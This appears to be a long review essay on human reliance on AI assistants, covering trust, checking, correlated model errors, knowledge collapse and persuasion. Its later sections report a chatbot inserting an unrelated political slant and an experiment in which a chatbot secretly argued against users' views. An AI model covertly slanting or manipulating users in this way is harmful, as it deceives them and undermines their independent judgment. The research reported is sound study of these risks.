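Researchers often ask people how much they trust an AI system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through people's behavior, concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on a system appropriately. The argument is mainly conceptual, since the review did not pool the experiments' results. Trust is a general attitude toward a system, whereas appropriate reliance requires a person to treat its right and wrong answers differently. Someone may trust an assistant because it tends to agree with her, or rely on one she distrusts because she has nothing better.

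Trust helps predict how often people follow advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system also agreed with it more often. The correlation was 0.43, so their ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement. But a person who becomes more willing to follow all advice accepts more good corrections, which raises her relative AI reliance, and also gives up more of her own right answers, which lowers her relative self-reliance.

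*AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (Kubsch, 2026) distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well a person tells sound answers from unsound ones, from the criterion, which is how readily she trusts any answer. Trust ratings mostly reflect the criterion, but a person needs sensitivity to do better than both the AI and her own unaided judgment.

How often people follow an AI's advice does not determine how accurate their decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy is 100% if they override the AI only when it is wrong, but 33% if they override it only when it is right.

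### Whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones

An answer's wording gives readers little help in judging whether it is correct. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 122 people questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, such as the probability it assigned to the option it chose.

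To measure discrimination, the researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. Participants scored 59 to 60%, while the models' internal confidence scored 75 to 78%. So the models' internal probabilities contained information about likely errors that readers didn't get from the explanations.

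Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models answered only 50 to 63% of the questions in each set correctly. A participant who expected the models' usual accuracy would have been too confident in them on these questions.

In a second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered their confidence. When the researchers looked only at cases in which the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, people's confidence tracked the model's accuracy more closely, but their own answers did not improve.

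The likely reason is that participants had no other source to consult. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model's answer would have been right in 39%. A warning that an answer is doubtful doesn't provide a better one, but a patient at home could use it to decide when to call her pharmacist.

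These models are old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. But readers haven't necessarily become better at spotting the remaining mistakes, which may be harder to notice.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports an experiment in which 199 people were given six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot's answer to each, which was right half the time. Participants could question the chatbot, search the web or use another AI system, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

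Each additional standard deviation of trust in the chatbot was associated with 1.7 times the odds of a correct final answer when the chatbot was right, but only 0.7 times the odds when it was wrong. Across all six questions, these opposite effects nearly cancelled out, and trust did not predict accuracy.

People who judged a question too hard for the chatbot were better at rejecting its wrong answers, but they also rejected many right ones, and this second effect was larger.

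Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended much more on the person than on the question. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 opened none. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable influence on the decision to check. Most participants seem to have followed a fixed habit rather than checking only the doubtful answers, as an ideal user would.

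Opening ordinary web pages did not predict accuracy either. This is weaker evidence against searching than it seems, because Yazan and colleagues chose questions that confuse search engines as well as chatbots. One asked which country has the most forest per person. French Guiana has the most, but it is a French territory, so the correct answer at the time was Suriname. For the chatbot's wrong answers, the researchers picked the most common misleading answer in the search results, so participants who searched often found pages that repeated the chatbot's mistake.

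People who tended to consult a second AI system were more accurate, but they were no more accurate on the questions where they did so more than usual. Their advantage may therefore come from the kind of people they are rather than from the second answer.

Half of the participants got a warm version of the chatbot that began with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice those of participants who got a neutral version. Yazan and colleagues stress that the effect was statistically significant only for wrong answers, but the estimated effect for right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed significance. Warmth may therefore make people agree more whether the answer is right or wrong.

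### How often people check

When Suzgun and colleagues told six chatbots to cite their sources for answers about the news, the chatbots gave at least one link in 85 to 98% of answers. Users rarely follow such links. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that people clicked on a source cited in an AI Overview in 1% of visits to results pages with an overview. They clicked on other search results in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview.

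If people are no more likely to open a cited source when an AI overview is wrong, clicks on those sources can expose at most about 1% of its errors. Checking probably matters more than this figure suggests, because many searches are too trivial to be worth checking and people can compare an overview with the results below it without clicking.

Chatbot users seem to check somewhat more often. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), participants checked references most often when using ChatGPT, hovering over about 22% and clicking on about 12%. Participants were highly satisfied with most systems, including some with less accurate references. Users may therefore give a company little reason to improve its citations.

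People often know that AI systems make mistakes. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about "hallucinations", plausible but false outputs. Of those who used language models, 82% knew about hallucinations and 68% said they had encountered some. When asked how hallucinations affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a small loss and 31% a large one.

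Users who expected mistakes all along can reasonably keep the same level of trust. About one in nine users said they relied on answers more in everyday matters than in important ones, which is sensible if they check the important answers. But people can report only the errors they noticed.

Ryser and colleagues also cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. More than half reported making mistakes at work because they relied on AI too much. These employees eventually caught the errors, though often too late to prevent the mistake.

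### What helps people rely appropriately

Designers have tried to help users with prompts, explanations and warnings. Raees and Papangelis sorted such measures by their effect on appropriate reliance. The evidence for most entries in their list comes from one or two experiments.

Measures that made people think tended to help. One is "cognitive forcing", which interrupts quick acceptance of advice, for example by having people answer before they see the AI's answer. Second opinions also helped, as did explanations that applied general rules to the case at hand. Showing the AI's uncertainty had no clear effect, and neither did explanations based on similar examples or on the features that most influenced the AI. An exercise that gave people a poor impression of the AI made their reliance on it less appropriate.

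Steyvers and colleagues' experiment suggests why displays of uncertainty can have disappointing results. Well-chosen wording about uncertainty helped people judge when the model was likely to be wrong, but many experiments measure only final answers, and people without a better source will often give the same answer anyway.

Explanations tend to make people more willing to follow advice, whether or not it is right. In the hotel-review experiment, highlighting the words that had influenced the program raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, while relative self-reliance barely changed, from 72% to 69%. Trust ratings didn't rise, so measuring trust alone would not have detected the change.

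*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern. Explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 38% of the time with explanations and 40% without them. If an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more often will improve the overall score, even if they are no better at spotting its errors. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a meta-analysis in which adding explanations to AI advice made no significant difference to how well people decided.

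An explanation may be more useful to someone who trusts the system too little. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes giving supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, which is meant to reduce under-reliance without increasing over-reliance as much.

Measures that reduce over-reliance may also be unpopular. In an experiment on cognitive forcing by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it the most. A company that competes for users has little incentive to adopt designs that slow them down.

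Kubsch objects to relying on design for a different reason. A prompt protects people only while they are using the system that contains it, so he argues that schools should instead train the habit of evaluating answers. The habit would have to be selective, because checking every answer would repeat the work that the AI was supposed to save. Kubsch admits that nobody has yet tested this habit as a measured trait, especially when an AI is confidently wrong. People also need enough knowledge to notice when a claim seems wrong, and they often turn to an assistant because they lack that knowledge.

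### AI compared with search

Most comparisons of chatbots and search engines have found similar accuracy and less effort with chatbots. Yazan and colleagues summarize several of these studies. Liang and colleagues had people complete 24 tasks with Bing Chat and Bing Search. Participants performed equally well with both but spent less time with the chatbot and felt more successful. Kaiser and colleagues asked people to pick the best of several options. Those using ChatGPT chose about as well as those using Google but visited fewer websites.

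In a study by Si and colleagues, people checked factual claims faster with a chatbot's explanations than with Wikipedia passages, and about as accurately overall, but they did worse on the claims the chatbot got wrong. When Kim and colleagues had people answer medical questions, those with AI access looked things up less and scored lower than those without it. Searching the web raised the AI users' scores, but not to the level of people without AI.

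Search is also a flawed standard of comparison. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which searching online to evaluate news stories made people 18 to 22% more likely to rate a false or misleading story as true. A person who checks an assistant's answer with a search engine can therefore end up further from the truth, especially if the search turns up unreliable pages.

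The evidence is less clear on whether people understand a subject as deeply after using AI. In *Search or Chat?*, Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 194 people to research a familiar debate, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, with either a search engine or a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini. Participants listed arguments on both sides before and after their research, then explained their own position. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many new arguments they listed or how well they reasoned. Chatbot users spent more time on the task, contrary to the usual finding.

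With about 97 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. Its measure of learning was also imperfect. Most participants did not repeat the arguments they had listed at the start, so the researchers had to drop their planned comparison and count only new arguments, which depends partly on how much people felt like typing. The topics were old debates whose main arguments most people already know, and the researchers did not test whether participants' beliefs were accurate.

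By contrast, a much larger set of experiments by Melumad and Yun, cited by Yu and colleagues, found that people who learned from AI summaries developed shallower knowledge than those who used web search. The experiments included 10,462 people. Some of the evidence is participants' own reports of how much they had learned, but they also wrote advice for others about what they had learned, and the advice from those who had used AI was sparser and less original.

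Both findings could be right. A large sample can reveal an effect too small to show up among 194 people, and reading separate web pages may matter more when the subject is unfamiliar. People who read separate pages have to combine the information themselves, while an AI summary combines it for them. Shallow but correct knowledge may be enough for a woman who only needs to know whether to take her pill tomorrow, but she would need deeper knowledge to judge the next study on her own.

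### Medical decisions and conspiracy theories

A model that can produce the right answer does not always help the person using it. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom written medical scenarios. Participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a doctor. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or to join a comparison group that could use any source they would normally use at home.

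| | Models given the full scenario | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People using the models did no better than the comparison group on either measure. Some left out important symptoms, and some did not recognize the right suggestion when a model listed it among others. Leaving out symptoms is not over-reliance, since users cannot follow a correct answer that the assistant never gave. Failing to recognize the right suggestion is closer to under-reliance.

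The result also shows a weakness in the 1,000-question example, because an AI that gets 850 questions right in a test may get far fewer right when ordinary people describe the problem. The models in the trial, including GPT-4o, are now old. An assistant that asks about missing symptoms might do better, but a higher score on medical exams alone wouldn't show that.

Kubsch cites a separate audit in which doctors judged 5 to 13% of public chatbots' answers to patients' questions unsafe. This is a serious error rate for medical advice, but it doesn't show whether patients would have been safer consulting websites or relatives instead.

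AI has done better at correcting some beliefs that people already hold. Costello and colleagues (2024, *Science*) recruited more than 2,000 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each described the theory and the evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Belief changed much less in a comparison group that talked with the AI about something unrelated. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

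This is strong evidence that a language model can make beliefs more accurate, even on subjects where people resist correction. But the researchers had instructed the model to argue against the conspiracy theory, whereas an everyday assistant has no such instruction and may agree with the user. A model could also use the same persuasive ability to argue for a false claim. The experiment compared the AI with no correction, so it doesn't establish that a chatbot works better than a good article or a well-informed friend.

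### The case that AI interpreters improve public knowledge

People can gain from an AI system without catching many of its errors. In the 1,000-question example, the poor checker adopts 49 wrong answers to questions she would have got right alone, so the third premise is true of her. But she also corrects 256 of her own mistakes, so she gets 807 answers right instead of 600. The premise would support the argument's conclusion only if the errors she adopts outnumbered the ones she corrects, or did more damage.

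Under-reliance can lead to more wrong answers than over-reliance. At the rates from the hotel-review experiment, the person in the example would lose 225 right answers by rejecting good corrections and only 20 by accepting bad ones. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which some people were reluctant to accept a model's predictions even when the model was much more accurate than they were, and explanations did not change this.

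Warnings about AI can therefore leave people less well informed. Suppose a campaign makes a person more skeptical. Before it, she accepted 90% of the corrections she needed and kept 20% of her own right answers when the AI contradicted them, for a total of 832 right answers. Afterwards, she accepts 75% and keeps 50%. She catches 21 more of the AI's errors but rejects 48 more of its good corrections, so her total falls to 805. The campaign would still look successful in a survey of whether she had become better at catching errors.

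The sources people would otherwise rely on are often poor. In NPR's test, ordinary search pages left false stories unchallenged more often than chatbots did, and newspapers often repeat exaggerated press releases. Kubsch notes that personalized guidance once took an expert's time, if people could get it at all, and now costs almost nothing. Without a chatbot's imperfect answer, someone who can't afford a lawyer or wait three weeks for a doctor may have to guess.

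Faster answers also let people look up more questions. Suppose a person has an hour and 20 yes-or-no questions that matter to her. She could look up 5 of them with a search engine or all 20 with an assistant, and 80% of the answers she finds would be right in either case. If she guesses the rest, she can expect to be right on 11.5 questions with the search engine (4 looked up and 7.5 guessed) and 16 with the assistant. Experiments that give both groups the same number of tasks don't measure this benefit. But with the assistant she can also expect to believe four wrong answers that she looked up, instead of one, and she may act on these more confidently than on a guess.

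Better models can improve public knowledge even if users never learn to check better. The poor checker's total rises from 807 to 882 when the AI's rises from 850 to 950. This is probably the most important reason to expect gains over time, because developers can improve a model for everyone at once, while users have to improve their judgment individually. Those gains will come only if the model also becomes more accurate on the incomplete questions people really ask.

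These gains are averages, so some users may become less accurate. This could happen to a patient who asks an assistant instead of calling her pharmacist, or to a pharmacist who defers to an assistant that is right about drugs less often than she is.

Kubsch expects AI to widen the gap between well-prepared and poorly prepared students, because catching an error takes knowledge that the second group lacks. The gap in correct answers could still shrink. Suppose one student would get 800 of 1,000 questions right alone and another 300, and both use an AI that gets 850 right. The weaker student would get 850 if she always accepted the AI's answers, while the stronger one might reach 900 by catching some of its errors. The gap would fall from 500 answers to 50, but it would return whenever the students had to answer without the AI.

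## What changes when millions of people share a few interpreters

The fourth premise is that a few systems serve very many people, who therefore share errors. Sharing errors changes what happens when many people's beliefs combine, as they do in an election, even though it doesn't make any one person's error larger.

### How shared errors affect a group's average

Suppose n people estimate the same number, such as the cost of a proposed law. Each person's error has a typical size s (its standard deviation), and any two people's errors have a correlation r. If r is 0, one person's error reveals nothing about another's. If r is 1, everyone makes the same error. The variance of the group's average estimate is:

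variance = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

The formula comes from squaring the sum of everyone's errors and dividing by n². The squared sum has n terms that multiply one person's error by itself, which average s², and n(n − 1) terms that multiply two different people's errors, which average rs².

As the group grows, the part divided by n shrinks toward zero and only the shared part remains, so the typical error of the group's average approaches s√r.

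| | One person's error | Correlation | Error of a large group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People use many separate sources | 10 | 0.05 | 2.2 |
| People share an assistant | 5 | 0.9 | 4.7 |

With the assistant, each person is twice as accurate as before, but the group's average is about half as accurate. The numbers are invented, and some other numbers would reverse the result. If the assistant cut each person's error to 2, the group's average would be more accurate than before even if everyone made exactly the same mistake.

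The number of people who use the assistant also matters. Suppose its error is 5 and unrelated to other people's errors, and its users adopt its answer unchanged. The group's average is then most accurate, with an error of 2.0, when one person in six uses the assistant. If more than one in three use it, the average is worse than it would be without the assistant. But each person who switches to the assistant halves her own error, so nobody has a personal reason to avoid it.

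### Votes, markets, science and private decisions

Suppose 101 people vote on a question with a right answer. If each is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If all of them follow an assistant that is right 90% of the time, the majority is right only 90% of the time.

Now suppose the same 101 people each decide whether to keep taking a medicine. With the assistant, about 91 of them decide correctly on average, compared with 61 without it. Correlation doesn't change this average, but it makes the mistakes happen together, with all 101 people wrong one time in ten. For private decisions, that is no worse than the same number of mistakes spread out, unless one person's mistake adds to the harm from another's. For example, a false report that a bank is failing does more damage if every depositor believes it on the same morning.

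Market prices combine many traders' estimates, so a shared error can push a price away from what the asset is worth. Traders who spot the error can profit by betting against it, which voters can't do. Disagreement is one of the main ways scientists find mistakes. If every epidemiologist used the same assistant to review the literature and it overlooked the same flaw in the kidney study, perhaps nobody would think to repeat the study.

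### Whether different assistants make the same mistakes

People who use different assistants might still share errors, because developers train their models on much the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set, with 349 models, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

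More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On the first set, sharing a developer raised agreement by only 2 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. So as models improve, individual error will probably fall and the correlation between errors will probably rise. The group can still become more accurate overall. For example, if individual error falls by half while the correlation rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the error of a large group's average falls by 39%.

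Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of a set of math problems, about 2.5 times the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Voting or choosing among these models therefore could not get more than 94.8% of the problems right. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 17 problems.

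A wrong answer key can also make models look as if they share an error. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports 160 questions on which all 37 tested models were marked wrong. On a few, nearly all the models chose the same answer because the test was flawed.

The variance formula also shows how many independent opinions a panel is worth:

effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r]

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) examines nine AI models that judged the same 1,000 items. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39)). All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

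In forecasting, the correlation appears even higher. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among people. But Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. By this measure, two forecasters who knew nothing and answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. The 0.77 therefore partly reflects how hard the questions were, and the comparison with people is fair only if people's errors were measured in the same way.

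None of these tests involved interpreting a study or a law. Models might agree more than they did here if they read the same flawed press release, or less if they retrieve different pages.

### How much it would help to have more providers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week. Spiro puts the number of major models at roughly three to five. Business use is more spread out, and Chen describes companies that divide their work among hundreds of models from dozens of providers.

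A simple measure of concentration is the probability that two randomly chosen users rely on the same provider, which equals the sum of the squared market shares. If four providers have shares of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, the probability is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.42.

Chen found an average correlation of about 0.46 between models from different families on a mix of standard tests. Suppose the numerical errors of two users have this same correlation when their assistants come from different families, and a correlation of 0.9 when they use the same assistant. Suppose also that each user's error is 5. The market shares are invented.

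| Providers | Correlation between two random users | Error of a large group's average |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.90 | 4.7 |
| Four, with shares of 60, 20, 10 and 10% | 0.64 | 4.0 |
| Four of equal size | 0.57 | 3.8 |
| Ten of equal size | 0.50 | 3.5 |
| Unlimited | 0.46 | 3.4 |

Going from one provider to four helps more than going from four to any larger number. Beyond four, the similarity between different companies' models limits the benefit of adding more, and competition between those companies would not remove that limit.

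### An AI system that learns from beliefs it has influenced

So far the correlation has been fixed, but it could grow if AI systems learn from text written by people who have already relied on AI. Marchal and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of US news articles. If an assistant misreports the kidney study, a blogger repeats the mistake, and the assistant later retrieves the blog, the blog will appear to confirm the assistant's error.

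Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, built a mathematical model of such a loop:

1. Each person starts with some imperfect evidence about an unknown number. Nobody receives new evidence later.
2. An AI system takes a weighted average of everyone's beliefs. The weights represent how much each group contributes to its training data.
3. Each person updates her belief by combining the beliefs of the people she listens to with the AI's output.
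4. The AI updates its output from the new beliefs, and the process repeats until everyone agrees.

Two equations describe the loop:

AI's next output = ρ × its last output + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of beliefs

person's next belief = (1 − β) × average belief of those she listens to + β × AI's output

Here β is how much a person relies on the AI, and a low ρ means the AI updates quickly. The best possible result is the plain average of everyone's original evidence. The "learning gap" is the distance between that average and the belief people finally agree on.

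Suppose one group is twice as large as another, and people are four times as likely to have a link to someone in their own group as to someone in the other. The larger group holds two-thirds of the evidence, so it should have 67% of the influence on the final belief. With β and ρ both set to one half, the model's formula gives these results:

| Larger group's weight in the AI's training | Its influence on the final belief |
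|---|---|
| No AI | 75% |
| 50% | 58% |
| 67% | 69% |
| 90% | 85% |

Without AI, the larger group has too much influence because its members mostly hear one another. An AI that weights people equally (67%) nearly corrects the imbalance. One that learns mainly from the larger group makes it worse, and one that gives the groups equal weight overcorrects.

Acemoglu and colleagues' main theorem concerns an AI developer who doesn't know how separate the groups are or how much each relies on the AI. If the AI updates more slowly than a certain threshold, some range of training weights improves on having no AI in all the situations they consider. If it updates faster, there is essentially no such range, because a fast AI copies current beliefs, including distortions it helped create, while a slow one is tied less closely to those beliefs.

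This standard is demanding because one set of weights has to work for every level of reliance and a wide range of separation between groups. In the example above, equal weighting still helps if the AI replaces 90% of its output in each round. The larger group's influence ends up at 70%, which is closer to 67% than the original 75% was.

The same researchers also compared one global AI with several local ones. This version has two topics, and each group has first-hand evidence about only one. A local system learns about its topic only from the informed group, which also relies on that system more than the other group does. Local systems improve learning on both topics compared with having none. Replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one topic, because the global system must weight the groups the same way on both. For example, giving doctors more weight would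 help on medicine but hurt on tax law.

A real assistant can give a group different weights on different topics. Khan and colleagues found that models strongly favored a medical journal on health but not on computer vision. The theorem therefore better describes an assistant that is poor at judging sources than one that can tell which sources are good on which topics. The theorem's model also leaves out new evidence, such as a second kidney study, which could correct a shared mistake. It includes only one global AI at a time, so it doesn't cover competition among several.

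### The knowledge-collapse model

A shared assistant could also reduce the supply of knowledge that everyone draws on. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, distinguish general knowledge, such as how kidneys work, from knowledge of one's own case, such as one patient's symptoms. Their model has four main assumptions:

- Knowledge of one's own case has no value without general knowledge.
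- When people make an effort to learn, they find out about their own case and also add a little to general knowledge. They ignore this second benefit because it goes to others.
- AI gives accurate advice about a person's own case but adds nothing to general knowledge.
- General knowledge becomes outdated as the world changes.

When AI advice is good, people have less reason to make the effort to learn, so they contribute less to general knowledge. The next generation then has even less reason to learn, because knowing about one's own case is less useful when general knowledge is poor.

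The stock of general knowledge changes from one period to the next according to this equation, in which "drift" is how much the world changes:

1 ÷ next stock = 1 ÷ (current stock + new contributions) + drift

For example, if the stock is 4, contributions are 1 and drift is 0.05, the stock is still 4 in the next period, because 1/5 + 0.05 = 1/4. If contributions fall to 0.5 and stay there, the stock falls to 3.7 in the next period and eventually settles at 2.9. In the model, however, contributions fall further, because a smaller stock discourages effort.

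Whether this spiral ends in collapse depends on how strongly effort responds to its payoff, which economists call its elasticity. At the critical elasticity of 4, a 10% fall in the payoff cuts effort by about a third. If the elasticity is below 4, better AI reduces general knowledge, which then settles at a lower level. If it is above 4, general knowledge shrinks to nothing once it is below a tipping point, and when AI advice is accurate enough, general knowledge shrinks to nothing from any starting point.

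As the AI becomes more accurate, people's welfare can rise at first but eventually falls. Wider sharing of general knowledge always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely.

The results depend heavily on the first assumption. The woman with the heartburn drug could follow good advice to keep taking her pill without knowing how kidneys work, but somebody still has to study new drugs, or the advice will become outdated. The third assumption is also too strong, since Acemoglu and colleagues mention that AI has helped scientists design new proteins. In an extension where AI generates some general knowledge, the stock of general knowledge no longer falls to zero, but the other results hold as long as AI can't fully replace human effort.

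Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that nobody has measured the elasticity on which the result depends. It probably differs between fields. Doctors, for example, must train for years however good AI becomes. Kallel and El Louadi also point out that people may use the time they save to work on harder problems, and so add to general knowledge in other ways. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, criticizes the model for treating each generation as a set of identical people who never overlap with the next, which leaves out older people who pass on what they know.

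The main evidence for the model comes from public forums. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, and on Wikipedia. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, questions on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter relative to comparable platforms. On Wikipedia, people read and wrote less on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute.

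Kallel and El Louadi argue that the fall in questions on Stack Overflow could mean that people are producing less knowledge or that they have moved the same reasoning to private chats and company websites. A count of public questions can't distinguish between these explanations or show how many of the missing questions would have been new. One unanswered question about a new bug could set other programmers back far more than a hundred fewer questions about a common error message.

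Even if the knowledge has only moved into private logs, fewer people can use it. When a programmer solves a problem with a chatbot, the company that runs the chatbot may learn from the log, but other programmers and rival companies can't. To measure the loss, researchers could sample new software bugs and track how long a correct public explanation takes to appear.

### Who controls a shared interpreter

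Random errors partly cancel across assistants, but a deliberate slant in one assistant pushes all its users in the same direction. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users noticed quickly because the claims had nothing to do with their questions, but a subtler slant could last longer.

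AI can change people's minds. Hackenburg and colleagues had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with an AI or a human persuader. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
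| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

The AI's advantage came largely from the amount of information it supplied. Debaters took 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This matters for interpretation because people turn to an assistant to get a lot of information quickly. The result applies to text, and a debater might do better face to face.

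*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that seven models as a group were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive.

In these experiments, people had a conversation designed to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 people in three US states four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned participants to three groups for eight more weeks. In one group, the chatbot secretly argued against each participant's view on a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fit naturally. The other two groups used a normal chatbot, and one of them also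 had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, while a single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader three-question scale, the covert effect was statistically significant but about a tenth as large as the open one (0.034 against 0.36 standard deviations).

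The covert chatbot had few opportunities to argue about basic income, which never came up for 40% of the participants in that group, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. If the covert arguments affected only the other 60%, their average effect on those people was 0.034 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.06 standard deviations, which is still small.

Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade users openly to change their views much, and that open persuasion is easier to regulate and more likely to drive users away. This is good evidence against the fear that a chatbot could gradually change people's politics while helping them with recipes and emails. It is weaker evidence about a chatbot used as an interpreter, because someone who asks what a proposed law would do has already brought up politics.

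A smaller experiment in the same study comes closer to that case. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a favorable view of it and others a balanced one. The favorable version shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of eight weeks of covert argument. Three weeks later, a shift of 0.10 remained. So a one-sided answer to a question on the topic itself can have a moderate effect that lasts for weeks.

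The effect on an election depends on how many people ask. Suppose 10% of voters ask an assistant about a ballot proposal, and a slanted answer changes the votes of 10% of them in the same direction. That changes 1% of all votes, which is enough to decide a close contest. Human canvassers could do the same, but they would have to find these voters first, and thousands of canvassers could hardly keep their instructions secret.

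### Newspapers, Wikipedia and other shared sources

People shared interpreters long before AI. Millions read the same newspapers, use the same search engine and look things up on Wikipedia, and news outlets often copy one another. A fair comparison is therefore between people who rely on AI and a public that already shares many errors.

People who rely on AI assistants may even have fewer errors in common than readers of the same newspaper, because an assistant's answers vary with the wording of the question and from one attempt to the next. But this variation makes errors harder to correct. Everyone who opens a Wikipedia article sees the same text, and one reader can fix it for all later readers. Rival newspapers can criticize a printed story. An assistant's answer appears only on one person's screen, so a pharmacist who would have spotted a mistake about a drug never sees it.

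People's errors are correlated even without AI, and the results in this section's first table depend on how strongly. The table uses a correlation of 0.05 between people who consult separate sources. With the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites, the error of a large group's average would be between 3.2 and 5.5, compared with 4.7 for the group that shares an assistant. Sharing the assistant increases the group's error only if the human correlation is below about 0.23, which is within that range. So even if every user of an assistant makes nearly the same mistakes, it isn't clear that the group becomes less accurate.

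Some of the errors AI systems share may be ones people already made. Spiro compared the models' average bias in five subject areas with that of people on the forecasting site Metaculus. Before ChatGPT's release, the two patterns were very similar (correlation 0.87). Spiro suggests that models picked up human biases from their training text. Five subject areas are too few to establish this, but if Spiro is right, people who switched from relying on other people to relying on AI would often keep the same shared errors.

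Spiro also tested whether the models had influenced people's forecasts, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. He found no significant influence after accounting for movement toward the correct answer, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models and so had little reason to copy them.

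A shared interpreter can also correct errors common to a whole population. Averaging people's judgments doesn't help if everyone believes the same myth, but an accurate assistant can challenge it in every conversation, as GPT-4 Turbo did with conspiracy theories in the experiment by Costello and colleagues.

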